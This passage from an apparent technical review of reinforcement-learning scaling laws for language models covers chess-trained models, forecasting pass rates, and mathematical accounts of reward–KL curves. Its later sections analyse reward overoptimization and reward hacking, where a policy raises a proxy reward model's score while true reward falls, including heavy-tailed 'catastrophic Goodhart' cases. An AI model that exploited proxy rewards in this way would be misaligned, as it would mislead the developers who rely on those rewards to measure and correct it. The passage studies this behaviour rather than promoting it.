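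### Chess models trained from scratch

Using chess made it practical to vary pre-training as well. Shen and colleagues pre-trained models on human games from Lichess, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. They fitted the law to 36 such runs, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters pre-trained on different amounts of data.

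Rref, the fitted pass rate at a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, depended closely on the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in unseen human games. The rank correlation was −0.93 at 10^16 operations and −0.99 at 10^20, so models with a lower pre-training loss almost always ended up better at puzzles. A decaying exponential in the loss accounted for 98% of the variance in Rref at 10^20 operations.

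Two details make these correlations less striking. First, the pass rate before reinforcement learning already had a rank correlation of −0.92 with pre-training loss, so much of the ordering was already present, although the relation became tighter during reinforcement learning. Second, the values at 10^20 operations are partly extrapolated. For a 20-million-parameter model, 5,000 steps with every response at its maximum length would use less than 10^19 operations, so the value at 10^20 comes from extending a straight line well beyond that model's data.

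The slope m was harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of pre-training tokens was 0.84. In the joint fit, ten times as many tokens added roughly 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, and model size added somewhat less.

To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out runs, refitted the equations and predicted the missing pass rates.

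| Left out | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One run, with its pre-training loss measured | 1.0 |
| One run, with its pre-training loss also predicted | 1.9 |
| All 20M, 50M or 200M runs | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| All 680M runs | 4.8 |

The 680-million-parameter case is the closest to what a developer wants, a forecast for a model larger than any in the fit, and its error is about three times as large as the errors in the other cases. The law also predicts levels better than progress within a run. When the pre-training loss was predicted, the median R² within a run was −0.86, so a flat line at the run's average would have fitted better than the forecast. Shen and colleagues point out that many runs were nearly flat, which makes R² unstable even when the errors are small. That is fair, but it also means that the small errors in the table come partly from runs in which little changed.

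Only the 20-million-parameter runs came close enough to levelling off for a full S-shaped fit. The ten fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and a linear fit on pre-training loss explained 90% of the variation. This is the best evidence so far that a ceiling can depend on something measurable before reinforcement learning starts, though it covers only one very small model size. Shen and colleagues estimate that making the same measurement for the larger models would take about ten times as much compute per run.

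A repeat of the analysis on mathematics used 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pre-training again reached higher pass rates and improved faster. All 14 came from a single pre-training run, so the result extends the pattern to natural language but not to other model sizes.

### Other curves for other quantities

A log-linear curve also appears in a commercial model. Meta's April 2026 announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark*, reports that the model's pass rate and pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts) on the training problems grew log-linearly with training steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly.

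Meta's curves show regular growth, but they can't be used to test a scaling law because Meta published no coefficients or forecast errors. Training steps are also an inconsistent measure of compute here, because the compute per step probably changed during training. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model's responses grew, shrank sharply, then grew again. Pass@16 rose, whereas in the chess experiments it stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest models, though the chess puzzles were held out from training.

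A saturating curve did better in an experiment with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, trained models to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. The problems required the model to search further and further ahead, and it moved on to a harder stage whenever it reached 98% accuracy. The researchers fitted the search depth reached, ℓ, with a power law and with a saturating exponential,

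ℓ = ℓmax (1 − exp(−(C/C0)^q)),

using the first 70% of the completed stages to predict the rest.

| Model | Fitted ceiling (steps ahead) | Forecast error, power law | Forecast error, saturating exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 82 | 16.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 324 | 23.9 | 17.1 |

Pythia-1.4B had reached 75 steps, or 91% of its fitted ceiling, by the end of training. The saturating curve fit much better than the alternative for that model, but only modestly better for Qwen3-0.6B. As with the log-sigmoid law, the evidence for a ceiling is strongest in runs that have nearly reached it.

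Within the Pythia family, the ceiling rose with size, from 51 at 410 million parameters to 82 at 1.4 billion and 235 at 2.8 billion. Qwen3-0.6B had a higher ceiling than all three models despite being smaller than two of them, so parameter count can't predict the ceiling across families. Pre-training evidently matters a good deal, since starting Qwen3-0.6B from random parameters lowered its ceiling to about 120.

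These groups and Khatri and colleagues have fitted four families of curve to several different quantities:

| Study | Quantity | Plotted against | Curve | Has a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate, held-out problems | GPU-hours | Log-sigmoid | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | Error rate, held-out problems | Operations or examples | Power law | Only at zero errors |
| Shen and colleagues | Pass rate, chess puzzles | Operations | Log-linear | No |
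| Meta | Pass rate, training problems | Steps | Log-linear | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Search depth | Operations | Saturating exponential | Yes |

The disagreement is smaller than the list suggests. Over a limited range, a power law in the error rate is close to a log-linear law in the pass rate. If the error rate is 60% and k is 0.1, ten times as much compute lowers the error rate to 47.7% under the power law and 46.2% under the corresponding log-linear law. The log-sigmoid law is also nearly log-linear around its midpoint. The curves differ mainly near the start and the end of long runs, where few groups have data. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) presents the log-sigmoid law alongside Tan and colleagues' power law and treats them as "a reading device rather than a universal law".

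The coefficients are harder to reconcile than the curves. An exponent B, an efficiency k and a slope m all describe how quickly a model improves, but converting one into another requires knowing the ceiling and the position on the curve.

### The choice of metric

Whether a forecast works at all can depend on which measure of performance it predicts. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents, not language models, on the video games Starpilot and Craftax. They compared two measures, the average score per game and an Elo rating. To compute the ratings, they gave every agent the same set of game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

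Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. A law fitted to runs of up to 10^17 operations predicted the ratings with an error of about 6 percentage points in win rate at ten times that compute, and about 11 at a hundred times. The same kind of law for the average score extrapolated much worse in Starpilot and did not fit the original Craftax data. Game scores depend on how the designers distributed the points, so they need not rise smoothly as an agent learns.

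The Elo result implies a log-sigmoid curve for win rates. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. In Starpilot, the rating gains 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as C^0.6, and the win rate against that opponent follows a log-sigmoid curve with an exponent of 0.6. The limits of this curve are known to be 0 and 1, whereas the ceiling of a language model's pass rate has to be fitted. However, Elo measures an agent only against the other agents in the comparison and doesn't show how well it plays the game.

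### What can be known before the run

Most developers cannot vary pre-training and would rather predict the outcome of reinforcement learning from the model they already have. The obvious predictor is the model's score after supervised fine-tuning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this predictor on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned in various ways, the score explained only 43% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same fine-tuning examples kept raising the score of Qwen3 models but made their results after reinforcement learning worse.

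Two other measurements did better, raising R² by up to 0.5: the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises when a model has overfitted, and pass@k for a large number of attempts. Reinforcement learning largely turns occasional successes into reliable ones, so a model that solves a problem once in many attempts has more to gain than one that never solves it.

This also limits how far the chess result applies. Shen and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, so differences in pre-training carried through to the end. Kang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning and found that it could change the outcome in ways the score did not reflect. Pre-training losses are also hard to compare between model families that use different data and tokenizers. Pre-training loss is therefore a good predictor among models that share a training recipe, but nobody has shown that it works across laboratories.

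The most regular relationship so far is between the pass rate at a fixed amount of compute and pre-training loss, which can be measured before reinforcement learning starts. The next most regular is for the rate of improvement, which grows with model size within the Qwen2.5 family and with the number of pre-training tokens in the chess models. In the older experiments on reward against KL divergence, α and β also varied smoothly with reward model size, except that the α for reinforcement learning stayed constant.

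Predictions of the ceiling A have been comparably accurate only for the smallest chess models. No one has found a quantity that predicts the exponent B across models, and the only evidence that the midpoint Cmid can be predicted comes from the five Qwen runs. A developer can therefore roughly estimate a new model's performance after a moderate amount of training, but has to start the run to learn where performance will level off.

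## Mathematical derivations of the reward–KL curve

Gao and colleagues fitted true reward with formulas that have a rising term, αd, and a falling term, −βd² for best-of-n and −βd log d for reinforcement learning. Theorists have derived the rising term from an assumption about how rewards are distributed under the initial policy. They have also worked out which kinds of proxy error could cause a fall, but its exact form is much harder to derive.

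### Why reward grows with the square root of KL divergence

Let K be the KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial one, so that d = √K, and let μ be the average reward under the initial policy. Rewards are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, for every number t,

average of exp(t(r − μ)) ≤ exp(t²σ²/2),

where the average runs over the initial policy's responses. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two sides are equal. The condition therefore means, roughly, that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Any bounded reward satisfies it for some σ.

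The proof also uses a standard inequality from information theory. For any quantity that depends on the response, the average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of the quantity's exponential under the old policy. The new average can therefore be high only if the new policy has moved far from the old one, or if the old policy already produced high values fairly often.

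Apply this to the quantity t(r − μ), with t above zero. Its average under the new policy is t times the gain in reward, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the logarithm to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that makes the right side smallest. The slope, −K/t² + σ²/2, is zero at t = √(2K)/σ, and there the two terms are equal and add up to

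gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Doubling the largest possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence. Best-of-n sampling provides a check on this relationship, because the expected maximum of n normal draws is known.

| n | KL (nats) | Bound | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

At n = 1,000 the bound is only 6% too high.

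Youssef Mroueh of IBM applied this bound to alignment in 2024, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Statisticians had already used a similar square-root bound to measure selection bias in data analysis. Mroueh argued that the curve seen in alignment experiments reflects a limit that no algorithm can exceed, since the proof uses only K and the initial distribution of rewards. If high rewards are more common than the sub-Gaussian condition allows, the limit can be higher. For one such class of distributions, the limit has an extra term proportional to K.

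The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, so it also shows how close to the origin the reinforcement-learning formula fails. If the gold scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, the gain per unit of d cannot exceed √2 ≈ 1.41. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the formula exceeds this limit only when d is below 0.017, a divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

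### The exact gain of the best possible policy

An upper bound does not say how much reward the best policy actually gains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 paper from Apple, gives the exact amount for the policy that maximises average reward minus λK, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. That policy is known to be

π(y | x) = π_init(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r = λ log(π/π_init) + λ log Z. Average this expression over responses from π, then over responses from π_init, and subtract. The term with Z cancels, which leaves

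gain = λ · [KL(π ‖ π_init) + KL(π_init ‖ π)].

The second divergence runs in the opposite direction, from the initial policy to the trained one. For normally distributed rewards, both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ²/λ = σ√(2K) and the square-root law is exact.

For other rewards it is only approximate. Suppose a checker passes half of the initial policy's responses and 90% of those from the best policy for λ = 0.455. The KL divergences between the two policies, one in each direction, are 0.37 and 0.51 nats. Multiplying their sum by λ gives 0.40, which is the actual rise in the pass rate. The square-root bound, with σ = 0.5, is 0.43.

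The Apple paper also rewrites the gain as a covariance over the initial policy's responses, so anyone can estimate it from samples without training. The paper estimated it from 10,000 responses per prompt for two models, a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search of training settings.

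The square root describes the best reward available at each divergence, but the reward in a reinforcement-learning run can follow any path below that maximum. The derivation therefore accounts well for best-of-n, but it does not explain why the proxy score in the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues also grew almost in proportion to d.

### Adding the amount of training data

The bound so far assumes nothing about how the policy learns which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues added M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

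Their model has a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward. A prompt makes a random subset of them admissible as answers, and each response is admissible with probability p. The data consist of M pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the rewards or the prompt. Any policy that uses these labels and stays within divergence K satisfies

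gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the earlier bound, and the other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average are admissible for the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average, μ. The policy therefore cannot do better than the best admissible response in the data. Replacing K with log(1 + 2pM) in the earlier derivation bounds the expected reward of that response.

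The quantity p represents the overlap between prompts. If p is 1, every comparison is informative about every prompt. If p is small, most comparisons concern responses that are irrelevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise and don't estimate it.

If M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, then on average up to 6,000 of the compared responses are admissible, and log 6,001 is 8.7. The gain can grow with the divergence up to 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 16,000 samples, and it cannot exceed 4.17σ after that. With p = 1, the limit is 5.16σ. With p = 0.01, raising the limit from 4.17σ to 5.17σ would take about 107 times as many comparisons, or 32 million.

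Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable dataset can come within a constant factor of the bound. Their dataset compares every pair in a small set of responses, which reveals the set's full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can have 774 responses. If all of them are admissible, the best one is on average about 3.2σ above the mean, while the bound is 5.16σ. The ratio of the bound to this average approaches √2 as the dataset grows. A similar guarantee holds when the labels are noisy, with a constant that depends on the noise.

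### Testing the logarithm

To test the predicted growth with M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-Nemotron family as the true reward. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies, built from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward at any amount of selection.

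They fitted this peak with a + b√(log M) and three rival forms, each with two free constants. The table gives R², the share of the variation each form explained. For these rows, they reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the optimal KL-penalised policy. Best-of-n gave similar results.

| Proxy | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
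| 0.6B | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It distinguishes much less well between √(log M) and log M, because the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise over this range. With exact labels, a statistical test favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies and found no difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better.

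The constants a and b were free, so the fit tests the shape of the curve, not the size of the gain. Each gradient update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data received a single update. Some of the early rise could therefore come from longer training rather than more information. The true rewards were also not normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers checked in detail. If anything, this makes the good fit more impressive, because the law seems to hold even when one of its assumptions fails.

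This is closer to Planck's theoretical derivation of December 1900 than to the formula he fitted to data that October, because the theory supplied a form for the relationship between peak reward and data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe. But neither the theorem nor the fits describe how the reward falls after the peak.

### Independent noise lowers the slope but causes no decline

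Gao and colleagues themselves considered a simple model of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and with variances σ² and τ². Among responses with proxy score s, the average true reward is

s · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the proxy score comes from noise rather than true reward. The best policy at divergence K then gains σ√K in true reward, about 71% of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly. Gao and colleagues use this model to interpret α. The proxy score and the rising part of the true reward both grow roughly in proportion to d, and the difference between their slopes measures how much of the optimization went into selecting noise.

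In this model the true reward never falls as the proxy score rises, however large the noise. The decline therefore needs a different cause.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) gave a more general argument using a softened version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring responses without always choosing the highest. As the selection gets stronger, the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy score across the current policy's responses. The true reward peaks when this covariance reaches zero, where higher proxy scores no longer go with better responses.

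The same rule holds for the best KL-penalised policy. Write the proxy score as the true reward V plus an error X, and the covariance becomes

variance of V + covariance of V and X.

If V and X are independent under the initial policy, they stay independent under the optimized one, because the weight exp((V + X)/λ) splits into one factor for V and another for X. Their covariance is then zero, and the variance of V cannot be negative, so independent error cannot make the true reward fall under this policy. This holds whether or not the error is normal, as long as the average of exp(X/λ) is finite. A decline requires either an error that gets worse as responses get worse or an error with very heavy tails.

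### How many turning points?

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as best-of-n selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured would be one of the four patterns possible under the theorem.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it is false in that generality. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy scores are in the top 0.01% or between the top 10% and the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 25, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. This happened in practice on the riddle about holes and water, where the gold score rose, fell and rose again.

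The conclusion does hold if average true reward, as a function of proxy rank, changes direction at most once. That is plausible for an average over many prompts, because extra turns for individual prompts tend to cancel. Even then, the theorem gives only the number of turning points and no formula for the curve.

### Distribution shift

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to *distribution shift*, in which optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores, even past the point where extra length helps. On this account, β measures how fragile the reward model is, which fits the finding that β is smaller for larger reward models.

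In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved theorems that formalize this idea. They assume that the reward model is accurate on average, with a mean squared error of ε² over the initial policy's responses. Like accuracy on held-out comparisons, this average gives little information about the reward model's errors on the rare responses that strong optimization selects.

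Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy is exactly right except on one response in 10,000, where the true reward is 0 but the proxy gives 1. The typical error, ε, is only 0.01. Best-of-n then performs as follows.

| n | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
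| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can deteriorate in this way once n passes a threshold. They also proved a limit on every selection method. Let C measure how much more often an ideal policy gives its responses than the initial policy does. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the initial policy allows, there is a case in which the method falls at least ¼√(Cε²) short of an ideal policy with that C or a smaller one. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

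However, a policy can fall short of the ideal without getting worse as optimization increases. Huang and colleagues designed a method that stops favouring high scores once they become too rare to trust, and proved that its performance does not deteriorate as n grows. In their experiment on grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while the accuracy of their method did not fall. The decline therefore depends on how a policy uses the proxy as well as on the proxy's errors.

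Distribution shift is the most convincing explanation of why the true reward falls, but it doesn't determine the curve's shape. In the example, nearly all the reward disappears between 6 and 10 nats, a far more abrupt drop than the −βd² term gives. Averaging over prompts would smooth the drop. If each prompt had its own threshold, the thresholds were spread evenly over log n, and each failure reduced the reward by the same amount, the average loss would grow with log n and so roughly with d², as in the best-of-n formula. But nobody has measured how the thresholds are spread, and a different spread would produce a different curve.

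Another candidate is a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. Optimizing such a proxy causes unlimited losses under certain conditions. Gao and colleagues note that the model's curves in toy environments look very similar to theirs, although similar curves alone do not show that the mechanism is the same.

### Heavy-tailed errors

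The square-root bound requires extreme rewards to be rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a reward exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Their main theorem is that with heavy-tailed proxy scores, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The construction adds a little probability to responses with extreme scores. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that raises their frequency to one in a thousand increases the average score by at least one point, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to one in a million also adds at least one point, but with a divergence of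 only about 0.00003 nats. If scores are normally distributed, raising the average by one standard deviation requires at least half a nat.

If the true reward has light tails, the square-root bound still applies to it. A policy with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy then has almost the same true reward, however high its proxy score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, and a KL penalty does not reliably prevent it.

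They also studied a simpler form of optimization, which accepts only responses with proxy scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error, so the average true reward returns to its initial value as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

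Heavy-tailed error can thus produce a rise followed by a fall, but in this theorem the true reward ends at its starting value. The fitted formulas instead predict that it drops below that value for large d.

The measurements also count against heavy tails as the explanation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that most of the score distributions looked close to normal. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually high. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. More powerful search methods might find worse cases, and OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than these two.

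Kwa and colleagues therefore explain the measured decline by dependence between error and true reward, which agrees with the covariance argument. They also show that a proxy can be right on average at every level of quality and still fail. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for unusually good or bad responses, but has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one unit of the average. The most extreme proxy scores then come from mediocre responses, so the true reward cannot grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the stated distributions imply 1.)

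### A plateau, an unlimited decline and the missing logarithm

The bound of Aouad and colleagues levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), while both formulas of Gao and colleagues go to minus infinity. These results are compatible, since a policy's true reward can fall while staying below an upper bound. But nothing in the 2026 model makes the reward fall. Its proof of what a policy can achieve uses a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the labels. Any increase in the average proxy score then raises the average true reward by the same amount, so optimizing past the data limit brings no benefit but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues advise against letting the divergence outgrow log(pM) because of overoptimization, but the evidence for that danger comes from experiments.

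The square-root bound also limits how far the true reward can fall, to at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and the invented coefficients from before, the best-of-n formula breaks this limit beyond about 146 nats, and the reinforcement-learning formula beyond about 560 million nats. The decline therefore can't continue at the fitted rate forever, but the bound doesn't usefully constrain it in the range that anyone has measured.

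Mroueh comes closest to a formula with a peak. He assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence, at some rate δ. The gain in true reward is then at most a square-root term minus δ times a divergence. If a single K could stand for both divergences, this would be

σ√(2K) − δK = d (σ√2 − δd),

which has the form of the best-of-n formula. However, the subtracted divergence belongs to a policy trained on the true reward, not to the one trained on the proxy. The result also concerns the optimal KL-penalised policy, whereas Gao and colleagues found the d² term in best-of-n and a logarithm in reinforcement learning. Mroueh's separate bound for best-of-n contains no decline at all. Above all, the assumption about overestimation already contains the fall that the derivation is supposed to explain.

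The Apple paper gives an exact expression for the damage done by a proxy, in terms of the exponential of the proxy's error divided by λ. This explains why a weaker KL penalty can magnify the effect of errors. Turning the expression into a curve requires knowing how the errors are distributed and how they relate to the true reward. The paper did not test the expression against a measured decline.

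No one appears to have derived the d log d term. Gao and colleagues chose it because it fit the data. Rafailov and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it also fit their win rates, and offered no derivation either.

A derivation would have to explain why the average gain per unit of distance, α − β log d, falls by the same amount each time the distance d doubles. It would also have to explain why a larger reward model reduces β but leaves α unchanged, and why best-of-n sampling follows a different curve with the same reward model. Theorems about the best policy at each KL divergence are unlikely to be enough, because PPO does not find that policy. The logarithm may depend on the path training takes, so deriving it would probably require modeling the successive updates.

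## Derivations of saturation and entropy loss from training dynamics

A theory of why the pass rate levels off, or why entropy falls, also has to model the training updates. Khatri and colleagues chose the log-sigmoid law for its fit and did not try to derive it from the updates. Several later papers write equations for the updates and solve them, and a very small example shows much of what they found.

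### One prompt and one probability

This toy model is only an illustration. A policy answers a single prompt correctly with probability p, and training adjusts one number, the log-odds ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)). The average reward is p. Plain policy gradient moves ℓ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, which gives

dℓ/dt = p(1 − p),

where t counts training steps in suitable units. The right side is the variance of the reward. It shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes nearly always right, because few wrong responses remain to compare with the correct ones. Late in training, 1 − p is close to exp(−ℓ), so dℓ/dt ≈ exp(−ℓ) and the odds of success, exp(ℓ), grow in proportion to t.

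GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). The equation becomes

dℓ/dt = √(p(1 − p)),

and the odds eventually grow as t²/4.

In the log-sigmoid law, the odds of the gain grow as C^B. If compute is proportional to steps, the toy model gives a late exponent of 1 for plain policy gradient and 2 for GRPO. The fitted exponents for the long mathematics runs were about 1.7 to 2.0, close to the toy model's value for GRPO, so GRPO's division may explain them.

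But the late exponents hold only when p is close to 1, and most of a fitted curve lies before that point. The next table shows the solutions to both equations for a prompt that starts at a pass rate of 20%, alongside a log-sigmoid curve with exponent 2. The entries are shares of the total gain.

| Steps, in multiples of the midpoint | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Log-sigmoid, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
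| 1/4 | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 85% | 80% |
| 4 | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.6% | 99% |

Plain policy gradient stays within three points of the log-sigmoid curve, closer than GRPO does, although its late exponent is only 1. The local exponent also depends on the starting pass rate. From a pass rate of 2%, plain policy gradient improves so slowly at first that the odds of the gain then grow 48-fold between the midpoint and twice the midpoint, a local exponent of 5.6. A fitted exponent near 2 is therefore weak evidence about which update rule produced it.

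### Averages, clocks and divisors

A measured pass rate also averages over many prompts, and the average can follow a curve with a different shape from those of the individual prompts. Suppose all prompts follow log-sigmoid curves with an exponent of 2, but the midpoint is 1,000 GPU-hours for half of them and 16,000 for the other half. The average reaches half its gain at 4,000 GPU-hours and 59% at 8,000, which gives a local exponent of 0.54 instead of 2.

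*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in pre-training. It fits an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and finds that the drops have much the same shape but happen at very different times. The heavy-tailed spread of those times accounts for most of the shape of the smooth overall curve. If pass rates behave the same way, the exponent B may mostly reflect the distribution of problem difficulty.

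Compute often grows faster than the number of training steps because responses get longer during training. In runs that Cheng and colleagues measured in both steps and GPU-hours, the slopes imply that GPU-hours grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.4. An exponent of 2 in steps would then be about 1.4 in GPU-hours.

The divisor also differs, because the ScaleRL recipe of Khatri and colleagues divides advantages by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. This divisor does not shrink as GRPO's does when the policy has nearly mastered a prompt, so plain policy gradient is the closer analogy. ScaleRL also drops a problem once the policy solves it 90% of the time, so much of the toy model's late phase never occurs.

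Finally, the pass rate in the toy model always climbs to 100%, whereas the fitted ceilings were between 60% and 70%. The model therefore explains why progress slows down, but not why it would stop below 100%.

### Checkers that make mistakes

An unreliable checker might seem a good candidate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the GRPO equation to a checker that accepts correct responses with probability TPR and wrong ones with probability FPR. They define J = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores correctness. A correct response then has an average advantage J/σ higher than a wrong one, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, and the equation becomes

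dℓ/dt = J p(1 − p) / σ.

If J is positive, the pass rate rises to 100%, and noise in the checker only slows the rise. If J is negative, the policy unlearns the task. In this model, random checker errors therefore cannot explain a low ceiling on the pass rate. Consistent errors, such as always accepting one particular kind of wrong answer, could explain it, but the model cannot represent them because it treats all wrong answers alike.

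When the checker sometimes rejects correct responses, σ no longer shrinks to zero as the policy improves, and the odds eventually grow as t instead of t². If it rejects 10% of correct responses, this change begins at a pass rate of around 90%.

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the unit-test verdicts at random. They ran each configuration five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

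| J | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning depended on the sign of J, as predicted. The software gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit, which may have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. The experiment was too short to test whether noisy and perfect checkers lead to the same final accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

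They also take the difference between the two runs with J = 0.3 as support for their late-time result. But that result predicts faster convergence when the checker never rejects a correct response, and the run with such a checker did worse. The equation does predict the right order at this early stage. At a pass rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 for the checker that rejects 70% of correct responses and 0.44 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong ones, so learning is initially 2.3 times as fast with the first checker.

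The GRPO equation's only resting point besides p = 1 is p = 0, where the policy never solves the problem and so gets no signal from it. A very small p has nearly the same effect. With a success probability of 0.1% and 16 responses per prompt, 98% of groups contain no correct response and provide no signal. Ceilings below 100% could come from such problems, though nobody has shown that the fitted ceilings do.

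### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The toy model follows one probability on one training prompt. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng and colleagues seek an equation for the score on a benchmark that the policy did not train on.

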